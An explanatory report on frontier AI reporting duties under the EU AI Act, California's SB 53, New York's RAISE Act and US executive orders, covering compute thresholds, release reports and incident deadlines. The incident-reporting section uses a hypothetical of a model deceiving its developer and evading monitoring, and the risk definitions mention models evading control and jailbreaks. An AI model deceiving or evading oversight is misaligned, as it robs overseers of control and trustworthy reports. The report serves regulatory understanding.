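# Regulatory filings and reporting deadlines for frontier AI developers

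## What frontier AI developers file and what a reporting clock is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that train such models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, must now give governments and the public notices that a model exists, reports on its dangers and how the company tested for them, and accounts of incidents. Most of these duties are recent. The European Union's began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's will follow on January 1, 2027.

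### Models, evaluations and who holds the evidence

Capability is hard to measure in advance, so laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A model evaluation is a structured test of a finished model's abilities, behavior or safeguards. An evaluator might grade a model's answers to virology questions, test whether it can break into a practice network, or try to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The last of these is a form of red-teaming, which the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Results depend heavily on test conditions. A model that fails a hacking test when given ten minutes with its safeguards on may pass when given ten hours with them off,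 so a score means little unless the developer also describes the test.

Outsiders can test a released model through the interface that customers use. They cannot see the model before release, the version employees use internally, the training records, or the company's unpublished tests. Whether a law covers a company also depends on figures in the company's own records. The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs a state department to consider, when it proposes new definitions, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

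*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the California law by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an evidence dilemma. Regulating too early may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Filings are supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while the rules are still light. But the developer has the most to lose from a bad test result, and it also runs the test and writes it up. Singer and colleagues therefore pair trust in the companies' expertise with government power to check what they report.

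Three laws impose most of the duties. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

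New York's RAISE Act repeats most of the duties California imposes, often word for word. It adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a registration requirement, and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of both.

The EU AI Act, a much broader law, entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Commission's AI Office supervises their compliance.

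### Five kinds of filing

A notification tells an authority that a model or a developer exists. In the EU, the provider notifies the Commission and must include information showing that the model has met the legal threshold. The provider may also argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The public sees only a list of such models, which the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and keep current. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about itself, listing its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. SB 53 requires no equivalent filing.

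Release reports describe a particular model at the time of its release. California and New York call theirs a transparency report, which the developer posts on its own website and may redact to protect trade secrets or security. A system card, the long technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. In the EU, the developer submits the equivalent, called a Model Report, confidentially to the AI Office.

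Developers file periodic reports because a model can be dangerous without being released. California counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a developer's use of its own model inside the company, called internal use, never triggers a transparency report. Instead, large developers send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. Large developers must also review their frameworks, which are public, every year.

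Developers file incident reports with Cal OES, the New York office or the AI Office. California and New York exempt these reports from public-records requests, but from January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual public report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Members of the public can also submit incident reports in both states.

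Securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public in the United States to file investor disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them online. These filings are meant to inform investors about threats to the company's business, so a danger to the public belongs in them only to the extent that it also threatens the business.

### The parts of a reporting clock

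A reporting clock is the time allowed to make a required filing after a triggering event. It has four parts: the trigger that starts it, its length, the recipient of the filing, and the consequence of being late. Six deadlines in the three laws break down into these parts as follows.

| Filing | Trigger | Length | Recipient | Consequence of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Model meets the threshold, or the provider knows that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
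| California transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None: due before or at deployment | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California internal-use summary | Calendar | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California incident report | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Cal OES | Up to $1 million per violation |
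| New York incident report | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| New York disclosure statement | Calendar, a change of ownership or a material change in the facts | Two years between renewals, if nothing changes sooner | The same office | $1,000 a day |

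The transparency report has the easiest deadline to monitor, because outsiders can usually date a model's deployment and check whether the report was online when customers got access.

Incident reporting clocks start when a company learns of an incident, since it cannot report what it has not noticed. The drawback is that an inattentive company gets more time than a watchful one. Suppose that on March 1, 2027 a model deceives its developer and evades its monitoring, seriously enough to qualify as a critical safety incident, and that an engineer finds the evidence on March 20. California's report is due on April 4, 34 days after the event. New York's is due on March 23, if what the engineer found is enough for a reasonable belief. The reasonable-belief standard prevents a company from extending the deadline by delaying a formal determination when its staff already know enough. The date of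 an incident is easy to confuse with the date of its discovery. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets the deadline at 15 days from the incident in its synopsis, but a few pages later at 15 days from discovery, the rule that became law.

The two-week clock for the EU notification can start either when a model crosses the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. A company planning a very large training run knows this well before the run ends, so the deadline can pass before the model is finished.

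A calendar clock requires a developer to file on set dates, whether or not anything has happened. The authority can therefore tell when a scheduled filing is missing, whereas the absence of an incident report could mean either that no incident occurred or that the developer concealed one.

In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Under New York's daily penalty, a full year without a disclosure statement would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer large under the Act. The heavier sanction is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

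Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It has been able to fine providers of the most advanced models since August 2, 2026. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with the provider as the first choice.

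### Duties, codes and promises

The deadlines in the table are legal duties, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission released it on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For companies that sign, the Code sets specific deadlines for the Act's general duties. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories two days from becoming aware that a model has caused, or may well have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Code also introduced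 the Model Report, which is due before a model goes on the market. Providers that don't sign still have the underlying duties and must show compliance another way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission.

California and New York may each designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to their own or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, meeting that standard satisfies the state's incident-reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates state law.

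A voluntary commitment, by contrast, ordinarily binds a company only through its reputation. Under SB 53, however, a large developer writes its own frontier AI framework, with few constraints on the substance, and faces the same penalty for breaking it as for missing a report. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Because these promises are enforceable, a cautious developer has a reason to promise less.

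### From voluntary commitments to disclosure laws

Frontier AI developers first made voluntary promises about testing and reporting. In July 2023, seven US companies told the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and report publicly on the models' capabilities and limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. No authority could penalize a company that fell short, but many developers did publish frameworks. California's legislature called them an established industry practice when it later made them compulsory in SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, it complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

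The federal government introduced mandatory reporting between the two sets of promises. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies had to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and how the weights were protected, and hand over red-team results. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, copy itself, or help people without state backing obtain biological weapons.

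On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent, in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to send an email by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 each year, listing any very large training runs or computing clusters planned for the following six months. The department would have replied with questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company whose large projects had ended would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. All the information companies submitted would have been confidential. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time,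 and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

The scheme was modest by the standards of industrial reporting, but it required developers to tell the government about a training run before starting it. The later state laws in California and New York do not require this.

The rule never became final. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. CIO Dive reports that he called the duty to submit safety tests too burdensome and harmful to innovation. His administration partly reversed course in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses.

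In 2024, California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have created a regulatory framework meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 is "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. It sets no standard that a model must meet and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

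Legislators narrowed the bill further before it passed, in response to opposition from industry groups. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm, so a theft of model weights that injures nobody no longer counts. They also made assessments of internal use confidential, removing them from the public reports. Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

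New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk reports that she signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026. The bill replaced the original article with a text based largely on California's definitions, plus the 72-hour deadline and the registration requirement.

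## Which models and companies are covered, and when the duty begins

All three laws set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, so the EU law can cover a model that neither state law does. The two states then sort developers by revenue, which the EU does not do.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Its provider must prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy posted by PPC Land (2025), describe this as a risk specific to the most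 advanced models that can significantly affect the EU market. The duties to notify the Commission, manage risks and report incidents begin at this second level. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation, but only below the second level.

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still qualify if it has such capabilities, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the Act and its recitals. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It weighs criteria such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can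 use. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. The experts on the new panel took up their posts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier model in nearly identical words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses, so a model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside both laws however large it was. Neither law lets an official extend the definition to a model below the 10^26 threshold. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original text of New York's RAISE Act also required computing costs above $100 million, but it covered any model made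 from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The amendments removed both provisions.

### What counts toward the total

Engineers commonly estimate the compute of a planned training run as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

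C = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the EU threshold and 18% of the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 56 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above the EU line? | Above the California and New York line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
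| 300 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Meta's Llama 3 405B falls between the two thresholds. Austria's regulator puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade magazine Digital Magazin.

The formula omits some of the computation that the laws count. The EU total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, and the recitals name pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The state totals include the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model can therefore pass the threshold long after its main training run. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement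 learning, the model becomes a frontier model only during reinforcement learning. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether a developer must count the operations one model uses to write training material for another.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. A company that exceeds that threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that a compact variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it is based on did.

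The states have no one-third rule. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the work brings them under the New York law. A company that downloads a finished model and adds a little training seems to fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, which is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. But the total for a frontier model includes the original training run, and a regulator could try to read the definitions of developer and model together.

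### Which developers have which duties

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, even if it hasn't yet reached that total. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), some duties then apply regardless of revenue. The company must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The requirements for a framework, risk-assessment summaries and New York's disclosure statement apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

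The revenue test includes affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation is therefore a large developer, while an independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors doesn't become one until it has a year of high sales. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028. New York's original law could cover developers before they had high revenue because it counted spending on compute instead, with thresholds of more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million in total.

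New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. Unlike California, New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

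South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, set by a government decree that adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Companies with qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

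### The EU notification, step by step

The process begins with an estimate of the computing power that training will use. According to the recitals, the two-week period can start before training ends because providers reserve computing capacity in advance and so know the likely total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says the guidelines state this explicitly.

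Suppose a company approves the budget for the 300-billion-parameter model on March 1, 2027 and trains it at a steady pace for 90 days from April 1. The company knows the planned total compute on March 1, so its notice is due on March 15, before training begins. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on May 20, and if the notice period started only then, the notice would be due on June 3.

The point at which a provider knows is less clear when its plans are tentative. The European Commission says providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The law firm Freshfields puts the point somewhat earlier, when it is reasonably foreseeable that the model will meet the threshold. A provider that decides halfway through a project to do extra reinforcement learning may not know before then that its model will meet the threshold.

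The provider sends the notice to a dedicated AI Office email address. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the required proof is, in practice, technical documentation with the estimated compute and the method of calculation. According to the recitals, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate the release and start talking to the provider, which is especially important for open-source models because compliance measures may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

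A provider that disputes the classification bears the burden of proving that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the case must rest on the model's capabilities. A company might argue that it trained the model inefficiently and that the model trails the leaders on every major test. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

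Providers of models that the Commission designates under its separate criteria can request a reassessment six months after designation, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, they must wait another six months before asking again. If a provider never notifies the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out about it.

For general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, the Act's rules start to apply on August 2, 2027. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed many other duties but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

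It is uncertain whether the Commission has published its list of systemic-risk models. Article 52 sets no date for the first edition, and the Commission's page for providers gives the notification address and names the relevant guidance but does not mention a list. Without a published list, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider has notified the Commission of a particular model or whether the Commission has accepted a rebuttal.

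### New York's disclosure statement and fee

New York's disclosure statement identifies a large developer and its owners. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act, requires private companies to disclose much more about their ownership than public ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more, directly or indirectly, or did so in the preceding five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement need only name owners of 50% or more. An investor with 10% would therefore appear on a private developer's statement but could be omitted after the company goes public. The public would lose little information, since federal securities rules already require disclosure of holdings above 5% in listed companies.

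The Department of Financial Services also divides the cost of administering the law among large developers in pro rata shares. They must pay to operate in the state. The statute doesn't set an amount or a formula for the shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would owe $1 million, far more than a year of daily penalties for a missing statement. If a developer fails to pay, the office can hold a hearing and then levy an amount equal to the assessments owed.

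In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn expects vigorous enforcement of the filing and fee requirements. He is less sure how the department will handle vaguer standards, such as what makes an incident reportable. A missing statement or payment is easier to prove than a violation of a vague standard.

### The unfinished review of the EU threshold

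The EU threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission can change it by a delegated act, without new legislation. MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to lighten the burden on local firms. Experts including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

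The review was still among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it. Later, the Commission's page for providers still described the threshold as "currently under review". There is no sign that the review has ended, and providers still have to use the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

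Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it has to rise as the frontier moves. But a model that could help an attacker in 2024 could still do so after better models appear in 2026, and a higher threshold would free its provider from the extra duties.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

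Critics object that the amount of computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. Digital Magazin argues that an efficient design can produce more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful model just above the threshold. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. Distillation makes compute a weaker indicator still, since a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one with a fraction of the compute. All the totals also cover only training and leave out the computation a model uses while working on a task, though the same model may solve much harder problems when it has more time and better tools.

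The main reply is that regulators need a test they can apply before the model exists. Nobody can measure the hacking skill of an untrained model, but its developer can estimate the compute needed to train it. The guidelines defend the measure on similar grounds, saying that it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. Defenders can also argue that a rough threshold is tolerable if someone can correct its mistakes, because crossing it leads to closer scrutiny and not to a finding that the model is dangerous.

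This defense is stronger for the EU than for the two states. A European provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that is below the threshold. The California and New York laws allow neither. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside both laws even if it performs as well as the frontier model used to train it. SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but leave the problem to future legislation.

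By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of both classes of developer. Under the text in AGORA, it must consider whether companies could tell in advance that a definition would apply to them, and how simple the test would be. Those criteria favor tests based on compute over tests based on capability. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to make any changes.

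Compute is also hard for outsiders to verify, which is another of the department's criteria. Digital Magazin notes that the totals for proprietary models are estimates, because developers have not officially published exact figures. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

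## Reports due before or at a model's release

Authorities receive most evidence about a model's dangers around the day customers first get access. By then, California requires the developer to publish a short report, and the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to send the AI Office a much longer, confidential one. The US federal government asks for early access to the model but does not formally require it. Only China's rules require official clearance before a public launch.

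### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish seven items about a new model, and large developers to add four summaries. The list below follows the bill, with invented answers to show how short a report could be.

| Item | Who must supply it | A short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | A web address |
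| Way for a person to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | An online form |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | A date |
| Languages the model supports | Every frontier developer | English, Spanish and Hindi |
| Types of output | Every frontier developer | Text and images |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | Coding, writing and research |
| General restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | No weapons development |
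| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework | Large developers | We tested for autonomous hacking and help with biological weapons |
| Results of those assessments | Large developers | The model reached neither of our thresholds |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | One laboratory ran the hacking tests |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | A safety committee approved the release |

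The first seven items are product information, so a developer below the revenue threshold can release a frontier model with a report that doesn't mention any dangers.

Large developers have to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. An attack in which a hacker directs each step and uses the model as an assistant might therefore fall outside the definition, however much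 damage it causes. A risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form would also fall outside it.

The law requires a developer to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so the report need not cover dangers that the framework leaves untested. The law does not specify any test, sample size or scoring method. It also does not require the developer to hire outside evaluators. If none took part, the developer can disclose that in the report.

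The main constraint on the reports' content is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

### What counts as deployment or a substantial modification

Deployment, which triggers the report, means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. SB 53 sets no minimum number of customers. A preview for 50 selected companies would count, and so would posting the weights online. Sharing a model with a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer can get outside safety tests before publishing the report.

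It can be hard to tell whether a developer has deployed a model or is still testing it. Suppose a developer gives a model to 20 banks, which use it to look for flaws in their own software and tell the developer how well it works. If the main purpose is to fix the banks' systems, the developer has deployed the model and should already have published its report. Sharing the model mainly to measure its hacking ability doesn't count as deployment.

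Developers must also report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but the law doesn't define the phrase. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A company that sets a high threshold will have to produce fewer reports, but it can face a penalty if it ignores its own test. Smaller frontier developers don't need a written test because they don't need a framework.

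OpenAI publishes safety documents for some updates as well as for new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, covers updated versions of two existing models and has sections on jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompts, and on deceptive interactions with users. On October 26, OpenAI documented another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It is unclear whether an addendum can rely on an earlier card for details that haven't changed, such as the supported languages. SB 53 calls for a report containing all the items, so it is more cautious to repeat them.

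### Redactions

A developer may redact its report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. For a report published on November 17, 2026, that period would end on November 17, 2031.

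The developer doesn't have to send the unredacted text to Cal OES or the attorney general. The copy it keeps matters mainly if the attorney general later investigates.

Because SB 53 requires only summaries, a developer can also leave out details without redacting anything. Suppose a model correctly answers 140 of 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus. If the developer includes the 70% score in its report but redacts it, it must explain the redaction and keep the score. If the developer writes only that the model stayed below its threshold, it has redacted nothing, so neither duty applies to the score.

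### The EU Model Report

A signatory of the EU Code must submit a Model Report to the AI Office by the time it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies what the report must contain. A release limited to the United States can trigger California's report but not the Model Report.

| Part of the Model Report | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Description of the model | Architecture, abilities, training method, expected uses, differences between versions, the principles the model should follow and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it) |
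| Reasons for proceeding | Why the provider considers the risks acceptable, its safety margins, the conditions under which that judgment would fail, and how it made the decision |
| Risks and safeguards | Risk estimates, evaluation results and methods, safety measures and their limits, protection against theft, and development plans for the next six months |
| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for using no outside evaluator |
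| Changes in the wider risk landscape | Developments that could alter systemic risks beyond this model, such as a much more efficient training method |

The evaluations section goes furthest beyond California's summaries. The provider must describe the tasks, the scoring and the steps it took to draw out the model's full abilities, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples help a regulator tell whether a model scored zero on a hacking task because it refused, because it tried and failed, or because the test software crashed.

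The provider must list all of its safeguards and explain their limitations. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at its full abilities. This comparison shows the AI Office how much the provider's case for release depends on the safeguards working.

Under the Code, qualified, independent outsiders should also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A provider may skip this evaluation if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the access and resources that evaluators received, but the provider can arrange for them to send this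 information straight to the AI Office.

The provider can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith and the provider promptly files an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape. For a model released on Monday, February 1, 2027, the full report could arrive as late as February 22, so the AI Office might first see the detailed test results three weeks after customers got the model. The Code doesn't require the provider to wait for the AI Office to read or approve either report.

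The Code's redaction rule is much stricter than California's. The AI Office receives the complete text unless national security law requires the provider to withhold something, so providers can't omit a result to protect trade secrets. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary, without sensitive material, only if and insofar as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories must also keep the Model Report up to date after release.

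For the first year, the AI Office could not compel a provider whose Model Report lacked detail to supply more information. Its power to demand information took effect only when the Commission's other enforcement powers did, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Technical documentation is a separate duty

The Model Report is separate from the technical documentation that the AI Act requires even for less advanced general-purpose models. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) includes a standard form for this documentation, which covers the model's size and architecture, its licence, where the training data came from, and how much computation and energy the training used.

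A provider must have this documentation ready when it releases a model, but the AI Office receives it only on request. Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to part of the documentation, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer their requests for more information. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

Providers of systemic-risk models must prepare both the documentation, which describes how they built the model, and a Model Report that justifies releasing it. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures on file, in case the AI Office asks for more than the Model Report contains.

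### Early federal access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials, then uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly how its model scored.

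Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides select together. These partners may get the model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give partners access on July 1, 2027 and release the model publicly on August 1, government access could begin on June 1, two months before the public release.

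The order disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Compulsory review had already met resistance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have required the review. A later draft had a 90-day window.

### What the government has done so far

Federal testing of unreleased models began before the order. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's work is broader than the new benchmark because it covers biological and chemical weapons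 as well as hacking.

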